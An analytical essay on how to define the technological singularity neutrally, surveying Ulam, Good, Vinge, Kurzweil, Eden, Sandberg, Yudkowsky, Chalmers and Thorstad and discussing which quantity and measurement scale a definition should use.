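# How to define the technological singularity independently of what its advocates and critics believe

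## Why the definition is disputed and what a neutral one must do

The technological singularity is a forecast that accelerating technology, usually through machines more intelligent than people, will end human history as people know it. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and heads of technology companies have put forward conflicting versions of it since the 1950s. In one, called an intelligence explosion, each machine designs a more intelligent one until the result is superintelligence, meaning intelligence far above that of the most intelligent human. In another, technical progress as a whole becomes very fast. In a third, there is a point past which present-day people cannot foresee events.

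Progress could become very fast without any superhuman machine, and a superhuman machine could appear while the world kept changing slowly. So two people can disagree about whether "the singularity" will happen only because they mean different things by the word. A neutral definition would avoid this by giving advocates and critics a meaning they can both accept before they argue about whether it will happen. Such a definition is hard to find, in large part because of the word's history.

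### The founding statements

The earliest known use of "singularity" in connection with technological progress is in an obituary of John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who died in February 1957. His friend Stanislaw Ulam wrote the memoir, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, for the American Mathematical Society. Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with him about the ever faster progress of technology and the changes in human life. He wrote that this progress appeared to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its known form.

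That sentence is weak support for what later writers have built on it. Ulam puts von Neumann's remarks in quotation marks elsewhere on the same page, but he uses none here and does not say which of them supplied the word "singularity". In a December 1957 letter, held in the archives of the Institute for Advanced Study, Ulam told the institute's director, Robert Oppenheimer, that his first draft was "written in haste" and still uncorrected, which is another small reason for caution. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function approaches no limit, finite or infinite. Ulam does not say whether he meant anything so exact. He attributes the singularity to technology in general and does not mention intelligent machines.

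The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced machines into the idea, though he did not use the word "singularity". His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though most writers cite the volume's copyright year, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but his argument does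 not depend on the date. It does have a gap, because a machine's ability to design a better one does not determine how much better the new machine will be or how soon it will come.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science fiction writer, connected the word "singularity" with intelligent machines. In a short opinion piece in *Omni* in January 1983, he compared the moment when people create intelligences greater than their own to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the piece as "My first in-print fling at the Singularity." Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a NASA symposium. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, claimed that people would have the technology to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would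 end shortly afterwards. He added that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes to it: computers that "wake up", large networks together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind.

Vinge knew he was changing the meaning. He wrote that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected only a glut of technical advances that nobody would properly absorb.

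The inventor Ray Kurzweil set a different threshold in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He dated the singularity to 2045, by which time he expected machine intelligence to far exceed all human brainpower combined. According to an archived encyclopedia entry, *Technological singularity*, Kurzweil held that earlier advances in computing "will not represent the Singularity" because they do not yet profoundly expand "our intelligence". He also expected people and machines to merge, leaving no distinction between them.

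Suppose a laboratory builds one machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. The decisive event has then happened on Vinge's account, but not on Kurzweil's, because one machine has far less intelligence than all humans combined. Good would predict that an intelligence explosion begins at that point. Under Ulam's description, we would have to wait and see whether human affairs went on much as before.

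Credit for the word therefore depends on the sense. Ulam was the first to use it in print, about technological progress in general. Nobody can now establish whether von Neumann ever said it, so Vinge goes beyond his evidence when he writes that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity". Eden (2016) goes further in *The Singularity Controversy*, claiming that von Neumann "forecasted" the singularity and left a "canonical definition" of it, although Ulam recorded only how things appeared in one conversation. Good supplied the mechanism, and for that reason the reference site History of Information credits him with the concept in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. Vinge has the best claim to the present sense, in which the word implies superhuman intelligence. In *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, a blogger called Socrates (2012)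 reproduces the *Omni* page and calls it the very first use in this sense, though Vinge's own note describes it only as his own first attempt in print.

### Eden's inquiry

Readers soon asked Vinge what he meant. In a post with the subject line "Clarifying Timing Claims", from a September 1998 online debate preserved in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hal Finney quotes the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson says that he and the philosopher Max More had both objected to Vinge's claim about timing, and that Vinge had only referred More to a reply he had given someone else.

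Amnon Eden, who later wrote for the Sapience Project, a London think tank, set out to judge the case against the singularity and found many valid arguments in it. But he recalls that by 2009 the inquiry had produced no satisfying result, because it was still unclear which arguments the critics were attacking. The accounts he collected disagreed about the singularity's causes, consequences and timescale, about whether machines or people would become superintelligent, and about whether it was an event or a period. It was also unclear whether the singularity was unique. Eden began to doubt that the notion was coherent.

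Eden took the question to philosophers and computer scientists at two conferences, in Barcelona in 2009 and in Munich in 2010. For the second, Eden (2010) circulated a list of questions: what exactly is being claimed, whether and how anyone can refute or corroborate it, whether a singularity is a sudden break or a long process, whether "singularity" is the right term, and what, if anything, is accelerating and by which measure. People normally answer such questions before a debate starts, but this debate was already half a century old. Eden also asked what evidence suggests some form of singularity by 2050, which put a date into the claim before anyone had defined it.

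Eden wrote his 2016 report to rebut people who dismiss worries about artificial intelligence, and he accuses some of them of attacking film plots. But the disagreements he lists are among people who expect a singularity, so on this point he is acknowledging a problem on his own side. He still concluded that the careful accounts share three core elements.

### Winning by definition

While the meaning stays open, either side can choose a definition that makes it right. An advocate can define the singularity as a time of rapid technological change, which has almost certainly happened already, perhaps several times. Once a critic concedes this, the advocate can go back to talking about superhuman machines as though the critic had conceded those too. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, declared that the singularity was under way and that it had no single tipping point. He was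 plainly right if the word means fast change, but the continuity of everyday life is evidence against him if it means that human affairs can no longer continue in their known form.

A critic can also rig the definition, by defining the singularity as the moment when intelligence becomes infinite. A physical machine has a finite number of parts and a finite time to run, so nothing could ever meet this definition, whatever the facts about computers. A published exchange came close to this. The computer scientist Drew McDermott had objected to the intelligence explosion on the basis of an open question in the theory of computation, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Muehlhauser (2012), defending a chapter he had written with Anna Salamon, accepted McDermott's view of that question but denied that it mattered, because an intelligence explosion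 in the chapter's sense required only that a program improve itself until it vastly outperformed humans. They disagreed about how much the term "intelligence explosion" implies.

Governments have now taken up this vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary controls and audits. The Hindustan Times summary, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, mentions no definition of the term, but an executive order of the same day gives it a meaning. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that in federal documents "super intelligence" means, for now, whatever "artificial intelligence" means in existing law, and that a proposal for a new definition is due by late November. The existing law covers machine-based systems that make predictions,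 recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. That would include programs that recommend films, which have existed for decades.

### Whether neutrality is possible

The philosopher W. B. Gallie offered a reason to think that careful definition will not end the dispute. In his 1956 lecture *Essentially Contested Concepts*, he argued that people will always disagree about the proper use of some concepts, including art and democracy, and that they are not simply confused. Such a concept expresses a value judgement. It has several parts, which different users rank differently, and it stays open to revision as circumstances change. Each party knows that others contest its use and defends that use against theirs. All of them trace their use to an original model whose authority they accept.

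The singularity fits much of Gallie's account of essentially contested concepts. It has several parts, and Vinge ranks superhuman intelligence above speed while acknowledging that von Neumann may not have done so. New machines keep prompting revisions to the concept. The word also carries strong value judgements, both negative and positive. Eden notes that it can stand for one of the greatest threats to human existence or for humanity's most magnificent transcendence. Rival camps even trace the idea to the same sentence by Ulam, which they cite with equal reverence. If Gallie's account applies, any definition that someone offers as neutral is itself part of the dispute.

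People can debate the singularity without agreeing on what the word means if they write down several claims, label each one, and argue about them one at a time. Claim A might be that a machine will surpass every human at every intellectual task, claim B that such machines will then improve their successors at a rising rate, and claim C that the world economy will double within a year. A critic may accept A and reject B, while an advocate may care only about C. Each can go on believing that the others misuse the word "singularity" without affecting the debate, because none of the three claims contains it. The singularity differs in this way from democracy, since people can agree on every fact about a country's elections and still dispute whether it is democratic. A forecast about machines or output, once spelled out, comes true or fails regardless of what anyone calls it.

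Gallie's worry still applies, however, to the words used in the definition, such as "intellectual task", some of which are nearly as contested as the original term. The reply works only as far as the parties can trace these words back to things they would both recognise if they saw them.

### Five requirements

A definition that is to serve both sides has to meet five conditions.

1. An advocate and a critic can both accept it. Kurzweil's "profound expansion of our intelligence" does not qualify, since a critic who expects the machines' intelligence to belong to the machines has lost that point before the discussion begins. Nor does "rapture of the nerds", a jibe that Eden records from the other camp.

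2. The claim could turn out false. Vinge met this condition when he described the world in which his forecast fails. Computer hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because nobody can automate the design work, the machines are very powerful, and nothing ever "wakes up". No imaginable history would refute "technology will one day transform humanity", because its defender can always ask for more time.

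3. The wording makes the event neither trivial nor impossible. "Some computer next year will be faster than any today" could be false, but nobody would bother to dispute it. Infinite intelligence fails in the opposite direction. Good's machine, which far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, falls between the two, since logic neither guarantees it nor rules it out.

4. Cause, date and value stay out unless the writer states them openly, as separate clauses that a reader can strike out. Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, describe the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation "before the middle of the 21st century". Taken as a definition, this would disqualify the same upheaval if it came in 2051. Good's wording fixes the cause in a similar way: if surgery or drugs made people superintelligent and they transformed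 the world, there would still be no ultraintelligent machine. Words such as "threat" and "transcendence" bring in a verdict on an event that nobody has yet seen.

5. It names the observations that would show that the thing has happened. Vinge's phrase about a point where "our old models must be discarded" names none: it leaves open which models he means, and who would have to discard them. "A machine has designed, without human help, a successor that beats it on a test chosen in advance" is a much smaller claim, but two people who disagree about everything else could check it together.

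The first and last conditions are hard to meet together. Each observation that a writer adds to the definition makes the claim easier to check, but also gives somebody a new reason to say that this is not what they meant by the singularity. Both sides can accept Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which contains no date and no praise, and the forecast that someone will build such a machine could prove false. But the definition refers to "all the intellectual activities of any man" without listing the activities or providing a way to score them, and the agreement may not last once somebody draws up the list.

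## Sorting the meanings in use and finding what they share

A neutral definition of the singularity has to start from the ways advocates and critics already use the term. The first step is to sort these meanings, and the second is to see what, if anything, the serious ones have in common.

### Sandberg's nine meanings

In his 2010 paper *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute listed nine meanings of the term from the literature and named some of the people who hold them.

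| Meaning | What happens | Proponents |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Ray Kurzweil; the futurist John Smart |
| Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | The computer scientist Gary William Flake |
| Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | I. J. Good; the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky |
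| Emergence of superintelligence | People create an intelligence greater than their own | The Singularity Institute, a research group |
| Prediction horizon | Rapid change or superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to predict from present knowledge | Vernor Vinge |
| Phase transition | Life or society shifts to a new form of organisation, for example when artificial minds succeed humanity | The Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin; the cyberneticists Valentin Turchin and Francis Heylighen |
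| Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis forces the system to behave differently | The physicists Didier Sornette and Geoffrey West |
| Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when change stops speeding up and starts slowing down | The forecaster Theodore Modis; the FAQ of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists |
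| Infinite progress | The rate of progress in some domain reaches infinity in a finite time | "Few, if any" |

The Singularity Institute's definition requires only "smarter-than-human intelligence", so Sandberg's label, "superintelligence", is stronger than the definition he cites for it. Sandberg (2011) repeated the list a year later in *Models of a Singularity (extended abstract)* but named nobody for this meaning. The only possible supporter he had found for infinite progress was the physicist Frank Tipler, in whose theory a collapsing universe reaches a state of infinite information. Tipler's theory is about the end of the universe, which few people who argue about the singularity have in mind.

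Many writers use several of these meanings at once, and Sandberg finds more than one in Vinge's 1993 paper. Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon open their chapter by treating "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" as two names for one chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly rapidly to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole. Their usage combines a process with its outcome, although other processes could produce the same outcome.

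Mixing the meanings leads people to misapply evidence. Figures for past growth in population, output or computing can help test claims of accelerating change, but Sandberg thinks they can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon. Evidence that technical progress has slowed since 1970 would therefore count against Kurzweil's view but hardly against Good's, because Good's machine could set off an explosion even after a century of stagnation.

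The nine meanings also leave open how the singularity would unfold. It might be local, with one machine or a small group advancing ahead of the rest, or global, with the whole economy speeding up. It might happen on the timescale of computation, hardware development, human life or history. Sandberg also mentions two disputes that Eden encountered, over whether the singularity is an event or a process and whether it is unique. Combining nine meanings, two scopes, four speeds and the choice between event and process gives 144 possible forecasts. Many are implausible, but two people can still agree on "intelligence explosion" while one imagines a weekend in a single laboratory and the other imagines fifty years of world industry.

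Sandberg thinks most of the discussion falls into three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. He took this grouping from earlier writers, including Yudkowsky.

### Yudkowsky's three schools

Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the three groups in *Three Major Singularity Schools* (2007), a post for the blog of the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim that goes much further. He lists himself as an advocate of one of the three, so he is not a neutral observer.

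The accelerating-change school includes Kurzweil, Smart and perhaps Alvin Toffler, author of *Future Shock*. Its core claim is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up, which means people are wrong to expect about as much change ahead as they have seen in their own lifetimes. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology, including artificial intelligence, will arrive.

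Yudkowsky names only Vinge as a member of the event-horizon school, and he regards its meaning of the term as the original one. The core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, that technology will shortly improve on those brains, and that the resulting future will differ in kind from the present. The strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because nobody can know what a superhuman intelligence would do without being at least as intelligent. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves you could know in advance only if you played at its level.

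The core claim of the intelligence-explosion school of Good and Yudkowsky is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop runs away like a nuclear chain reaction, because each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If each improvement triggers 0.9 of another, a single improvement leads to a total of ten, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and then the process dies out. If each triggers 1.1, every round is a tenth larger than the one before, and only physical limits can stop the process. The core claim holds in both cases because both have a feedback loop, but the strong claim holds only in the second.

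Yudkowsky observes that the three core claims support one another. If advances in technology speed up further advances, machines that surpass people will probably arrive sooner than people intuitively expect. Once such machines exist, their design work gives technology another way to speed up its own progress. The appearance of minds unlike any before them is also a good reason to expect a future different in kind. None of the claims proves the others, but evidence for one makes the other two more believable.

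The strong claims tend to contradict each other. Yudkowsky's example concerns Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals. Suppose a forecaster extends it past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the computing power available in 2099. If the future after such an AI is absolutely unpredictable, no such forecast is possible. If there is a runaway explosion, the forecast is possible but much too low, because machines will by then be doing the engineering at the speed of transistors rather than neurons. Yudkowsky stops there, but the event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict with each other. The intelligence-explosion school predicts that the ascent will be rapid and will reach superintelligence before it meets physical limits, while the event-horizon school holds that this period can't be predicted.

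All three conflicts soften if each school gives up a little. A forecaster who trusts smooth curves only up to the first smarter-than-human machine does not contradict the other schools. A weak chess player who cannot predict Deep Blue's next move can still predict that it will win, so "absolutely unpredictable" is an exaggeration, and the event-horizon school does not need it. But people do combine the strong claims in their original form. According to Eden and colleagues, Kurzweil holds that nobody can predict or understand events beyond the singularity, yet also expects that people will by then have conquered ageing, death and disease.

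A definition that combines the three core claims is therefore consistent, though it may be vague. Combining the three strong claims would define the singularity as something that cannot happen, so a critic could rule it out without any evidence.

### Premises and consequences

Yudkowsky complains that most other definitions of the singularity "lack separate premises and conclusions". His example is the inflexion point, which the Extropian FAQ defined as the time when technological development will be fastest. He asks why that moment is interesting apart from its definition, and what would follow from it. He thinks a thesis needs both reasons to expect the event and consequences if it occurs.

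Yudkowsky is a little unfair to the inflexion point. It implies that progress slows down afterwards, which people can check more easily than most claims about superhuman minds. Sandberg describes D. J. LePoire's attempt to check it for physics. LePoire assigned discoveries to subfields such as optics and quantum mechanics, fitted S-shaped curves to them, and put the midpoint of the whole subject at 1925. If LePoire is right, physics went through its singularity about a century ago and hardly anyone noticed, which rather supports Yudkowsky's doubt about whether the moment matters.

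The demand for premises is hard to reconcile with the requirement that a neutral definition leave out causes. A writer can satisfy both by separating the event from its premise and its consequence. In Good's argument, the event is the construction of an ultraintelligent machine, the premise is that it would excel at designing machines, and the consequence is that human intelligence falls far behind. A critic can accept Good's description of the event and still deny that it would have this consequence. If Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that sets off an intelligence explosion, the critic could deny only that anyone will ever build it.

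### Chalmers's three senses

David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sorted the uses of the word from loosest to strictest. In the loose sense, ever more rapid technological change leads to unpredictable consequences. In the moderate sense, there is an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described. In the very strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity.

The loose sense combines accelerating change with the prediction horizon, and it is weak enough that the internet may already have satisfied it. Chalmers reaches the strict sense by combining the intelligence explosion with a "speed explosion". The speed explosion assumes that processor speed doubles with every two years of the designers' work. Once artificial intelligences do the designing, their own faster processors shorten the next cycle, so the doublings take two years, then one year, then six months, and the total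 never exceeds four years. Infinitely many generations fit into those four years, so if each is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes every finite level. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics would stop this process somewhere. The strict sense therefore fails the requirement that the event be possible.

He also points out that the two explosions are logically independent. Machines might run faster and faster without becoming more intelligent, or each generation might be more intelligent than the last but take longer to build. His moderate sense of "singularity", which he uses throughout, requires only the intelligence explosion.

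Chalmers writes that the moderate sense is "perhaps" the core one. Yudkowsky had earlier said that the event horizon sense has the better historical claim, and Sandberg treats three groups of meanings as equally prominent. Three of the most careful writers on the subject therefore disagree about which meaning is central. Chalmers's choice is sensible for his purposes, but critics don't have to adopt it.

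### Film plots

Yudkowsky identified one further meaning, which he called "Apocalyptism", in which the singularity is something huge and unspecified that a group of eccentrics expects to happen. People get this impression when, for example, they read a blog post about a newspaper article on the singularity and miss all three theses.

Nine years later Eden blamed the cinema for much of the confusion. In *The Terminator* a hostile superintelligence sends robots to hunt people down, and in *The Matrix* machines farm human bodies for electricity. Eden argues that such films led the public to see the singularity as a war against malevolent robots, and that critics then attacked the films. Some critics even attributed the plots to writers who had carefully distanced themselves from such stories. The writers Eden defends mostly reject the idea of a robot uprising and worry instead about machines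 that are indifferent to people, as motorway builders are to an anthill on the route.

Eden also mentions philosophers and scientists who used films to illustrate their own ideas, so critics did not create this confusion alone. A definition can avoid it by leaving out the machines' motives. Arguments that robots will never hate people, or that they will love them, then do not affect the forecast.

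### The common form of 2012

Sorting the meanings lets people identify which claim they are discussing, but it doesn't settle whether the claims belong together. Eden and colleagues took up that question after inviting economists, computer scientists, biologists, philosophers and others to explain their concepts of the singularity, in the hope of turning it into a "coherent and falsifiable conjecture". In the opening chapter of the resulting book, they say that all the accounts share two features, acceleration and discontinuity. Acceleration requires a quantity that grows, so a writer who uses this form has to specify the quantity, its acceleration and the discontinuity that results.

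Different authors use different quantities. Kurzweil measures computations per second for a fixed sum of money, while Toffler looked at the total output of goods and services. Others count milestones, as the astronomer Carl Sagan did when he compressed the history of the universe into a calendar in which the steps from vertebrates to mammals, primates and humans come ever closer together. Accounts of the discontinuity vary as much, from an event lasting a few hours to a period of years. Eden and colleagues trace the word "singularity" to black holes, where familiar quantities such as density stop making sense and a horizon hides what lies beyond.

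The form becomes a forecast only when somebody fills it in. One version might be that world output will grow at a rising percentage rate until it doubles within a single year, and that after that human labour will no longer earn a living wage. This forecast does not mention machines, and an economist who thinks it absurd can still understand it.

Eden and colleagues treat acceleration and discontinuity as jointly necessary and sufficient for a *manuscript* to count as being about a singularity hypothesis. This is an editor's rule for sorting papers, and it can't be used to tell whether a singularity has taken place. The rule also omits the connection between the two features. If a writer predicted that computing would keep accelerating until an asteroid destroyed civilisation, the prediction would include both an acceleration and a break in history, but nobody would call that a singularity.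 The definition has to say that the acceleration leads to the discontinuity, as Eden and colleagues do a few lines earlier when they describe people projecting a rising curve forward to a break.

### Superintelligence as a third component

Four years later Eden revised the result, arguing that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share three characteristics: superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. In a footnote he explains that the 2012 chapter left out superintelligence because its authors took it to be implied. Eden (2016) also posted a shorter version of the same definition for general readers in *The Technological Singularity*, marked as a first draft and "to be completed".

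The footnote understates the change. One forerunner discussed in the 2012 chapter, the American writer Henry Adams, proposed in 1904 to measure technological progress by how much coal society consumes. In 1909 he drew history as a curve approaching the vertical, which he calculated it would reach by about 2025. His forecast has a quantity, an acceleration and a break, so it fits the 2012 form, but it doesn't involve superintelligence, so it is not a singularity by the 2016 definition. The same is true of Toffler's forecast that the shift from factories to knowledge would be a greater change than the industrial revolution. Yet in 2016 Eden still cites Toffler as an example of both acceleration and discontinuity, a page after writing that superintelligence underlies all singularity scenarios.

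Eden then divides the forecast into an artificial version, in which software becomes superintelligent, and a human version, in which people do by amplifying their minds with technology. The 2012 chapter had already separated these scenarios, and Eden now treats the difference as a main source of confusion, because writers usually describe the artificial version as a danger and the human version as a liberation.

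A neutral definition should keep this division but drop the hopes and fears attached to it, since software could be benevolent and a small caste of enhanced people could mistreat everyone else. The boundary is also not perfectly clear. Some authors expect engineers to copy a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. The copy would be software, which suggests the artificial version, but it would also have a human's memories and might consider itself the same person. Eden and colleagues place such copies in the part of their book about posthumans. A writer who cares about the difference needs to say in advance where such copies belong.

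### Testing the components against the nine meanings

If the components are what the meanings share, most of the meanings on Sandberg's list should contain them. The table below shows each meaning on its own, without anything its proponents add. Growth counts as accelerating if the amount added each year rises. This is the more generous reading because it includes exponential growth, whose percentage rate is constant.

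| Meaning | Acceleration | Discontinuity | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Yes | No | No |
| Self-improving technology | Yes | No | No |
| Intelligence explosion | Yes | Yes, if leaving human intelligence far behind counts | Yes |
| Emergence of superintelligence | Not required | Arguable | Yes |
| Prediction horizon | Not required | Yes, in what people can know | Optional |
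| Phase transition | Not required | Yes | Optional |
| Complexity disaster | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inflexion point | Only up to the singularity | Doubtful | No |
| Infinite progress | Yes | Yes, in the mathematics | Only if intelligence is what grows |

Under the 2012 definition, the intelligence explosion and the complexity disaster clearly qualify. Infinite progress might, although Eden and colleagues say they do not mean a singularity in a mathematical function. The 2016 definition excludes the complexity disaster, which leaves the intelligence explosion as the only qualifying meaning that anyone seriously holds. Accelerating change and the prediction horizon, two of Sandberg's three main groups, meet neither definition.

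So Eden and colleagues found something closer to a typical combination of meanings than to a core that all the meanings share. Kurzweil's forecast fits because he adds a "rupture in the fabric of human history" to accelerating change, and Vinge's fits because his paper uses several meanings at once. The claim that all accounts share the components is plausible for whole accounts, in which an author has already combined the ideas, but false for the ideas taken separately.

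The emergence of superintelligence is the most awkward of the failures, because many people mean exactly this by "singularity". Sandberg describes how it could happen without acceleration, in a model he calls "linear takeover". Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises by the same amount every year. For example, on a scale where people range from 100 to 110, machines that start at 40 and gain 2 points a year would stay below every human for thirty years, pass through the entire human range in the next five, and reach 150 twenty years after that. This steady change looks sudden to the people living through it, because they notice small differences near their own level and overlook large ones far below it.

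Under both of Eden's definitions, this is not a singularity. If it happened, a critic could cite the steady progress and claim to have been right, even though superintelligent machines ran the world. It makes more sense to treat acceleration as one possible route to the event and put it in a separate clause of the definition, which readers can remove. Those who think acceleration is essential can keep the clause, but the linear takeover then counts against their definition.

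### Reasons for distrust

Eden's 2016 claim covers only "careful" expositions, but he doesn't say what makes one careful. If somebody produces an account without superintelligence, he can reply that it was not careful. The 2012 chapter claimed that all accounts share the common features, so the qualification makes the claim harder to refute but less informative. To test it, someone would first have to set criteria for care, then list the publications that meet them, and then count the components.

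The sample is a problem too. The editors had asked their contributors much the same questions that Eden circulated in 2010, and authors who are asked such questions are likely to write about acceleration and discontinuity. The questions therefore partly explain why the editors found both notions running through the essays. The agreement would be stronger evidence if it came from people who had not been prompted.

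Eden's account of superintelligence raises a more serious difficulty. He describes it as the level at which IQ scores, and perhaps all traditional measures of intelligence, become meaningless. But intelligence is accelerating only if some measure of it is rising faster and faster. If the measure stops making sense at that level, nobody can show that the acceleration carried anything past it, and the forecast can't be tested there. Eden lists as an open question whether anyone can prove that AI systems are becoming more intelligent.

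He seems to have confused two situations. When a machine answers every item on an IQ test correctly, it has reached the test's ceiling, but a harder test might still separate it from a better machine. The claim that no comparison of any kind would make sense is much stronger. Chalmers avoids this problem by defining a superintelligence as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His wording is rough, but he assumes that intelligence can still be compared at that level.

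Finally, Eden has an interest in seeing his definition accepted. His report is subtitled "Conclusions from the Battle on the Legitimacy of the Debate", and a field looks more legitimate when its experts agree on a core concept. His interest doesn't make the definition wrong, but it means that approval from his own side counts for little. A better test is whether his opponents can use the definition.

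### Two critics who use the components

Eden presents the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson as a critic who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but rejects discontinuity. In *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, his contribution to the 2012 book, Chaisson (2012) measures a system's complexity by the energy that flows through each gram of it per second. On this scale, in ergs, the Sun rises from about 1 to 120 as it ages, plants reach roughly 10,000, and modern jet aircraft exceed 10 million. Chaisson concludes that complexity has grown faster and faster over billions of years, so he clearly accepts acceleration.

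Eden's account of the rest is too simple. Chaisson warns that his figures measure complexity and "not necessarily" intelligence, and he explicitly declines to call computers smarter than people. Theodore Modis, in a reply printed after the chapter, objects that by this measure a jet engine is a thousand times more complex than a mammal. Chaisson expects something to supplant humanity as the most complex system known, but this doesn't commit him to superintelligence. He also doesn't quite reject the discontinuity. He calls the technological singularity "real and oncoming" but denies that it is special, because he uses "singularity" to mean a major milestone in evolution and so also counts the origin of life, the first multicellular organisms and the birth of language.

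Chaisson therefore disagrees about uniqueness and importance, which are not separate elements in either of Eden's definitions, although Sandberg did list historical uniqueness among the points that people confuse. A writer who means that the coming break will be the greatest in history, or the only one, has to add this as a separate clause, which Chaisson can then reject while accepting the rest.

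In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, takes a three-part definition from Eden and his co-authors (2012). He specifies each part before arguing against the resulting hypothesis. The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents that improve themselves. Its growth is exponential or hyperbolic and continues for a long time. (In hyperbolic growth the percentage rate rises with the quantity, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.) The discontinuity comes when machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people are firmly in control of human destiny. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a sound concept, and he directs his objections at the claim about growth.

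Thorstad also sets aside several weaker economic claims, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention, to make clear that he is not attacking them. He shows that the 2012 form can express everything Eden added in 2016, because in his own version he introduces superintelligence when he specifies the quantity and the discontinuity.

An advocate may still think Thorstad's requirement for growth is too strict. Chalmers's moderate sense requires machines to design more intelligent machines until they far surpass people, but it doesn't require growth to follow a particular curve. An explosion that came in bursts separated by long pauses would meet Chalmers's definition but might not meet Thorstad's. The two can at least see that they disagree about the growth requirement, and they can argue about it without first settling what "singularity" means.

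## Choosing the quantity that grows and a scale to measure it

Defining the singularity requires choosing a quantity that grows and then a scale to measure it. Thorstad chooses general intelligence as the quantity, Kurzweil chooses computations per dollar, and an economist might prefer output. Writers usually argue about the quantity and say little about the scale, although the choice of scale alone can make the same history look like an explosion or a slowdown.

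### Five candidates

| Quantity | What people can measure | What the figures miss |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | Operations per second for a fixed sum | Whether anyone has programs worth running |
| Research output | Papers, patents or proofs per year | How much each one matters |
| Economic output | Goods and services at constant prices | Who or what produced them |
| Specific cognitive capacities | Scores at programming, chess and so on | Whether other capacities rise too |
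| General intelligence | Nothing that everyone accepts | Unknown until somebody proposes a measure |

Computing power is the easiest of these to measure, but it is among the furthest from what people care about. Chalmers thought in 2010 that software was the main obstacle to human-level AI, because nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. If he was right, computing per dollar could have risen a millionfold without producing human-level AI.

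Research output is a more relevant measure, since new science is a large part of what advocates hope for. But a laboratory can triple its paper count by splitting each paper into three, and weighting papers by importance requires the judgement that counting was meant to avoid.

Statisticians already publish figures for economic output, and the economist William Nordhaus has used them to build tests of the singularity. But output can grow explosively without any superintelligence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) describes a model by Robin Hanson in which computers run copies of scanned human brains, so anyone who buys a computer also gets a skilled worker. The economy in this model doubles in months, though none of its workers is more intelligent than the people alive today.

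The remaining candidate is intelligence, either as one general quantity or as separate capacities. It is the quantity most advocates have in mind, and by far the hardest to measure.

### What each kind of scale allows

A ranking gives only the order, like the finishing places in a race. An interval scale also makes differences meaningful. On the Celsius scale, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so one plank can be twice as long as another.

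The claim "Some machine will be more intelligent than every human" requires only a ranking. "As far above us as we are above mice" requires a scale on which differences can be compared, and "orders of magnitude more intelligent" requires a ratio scale. People easily confuse these claims. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and a human scores 100. A machine as far above the human as the human is above the mouse scores 199 if "far" means a difference, and 10,000 if it means a ratio.

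IQ scores can't show how many times more intelligent one mind is than another, because they are based on a person's standing among other people. Psychologists set the average at 100 and the standard deviation at 15 points, so a score of 145 means that someone does better than about 99.9 per cent of the population. A score of 200 would not mean twice the intelligence of an average person, and a machine that beats everyone would have no population to be ranked in.

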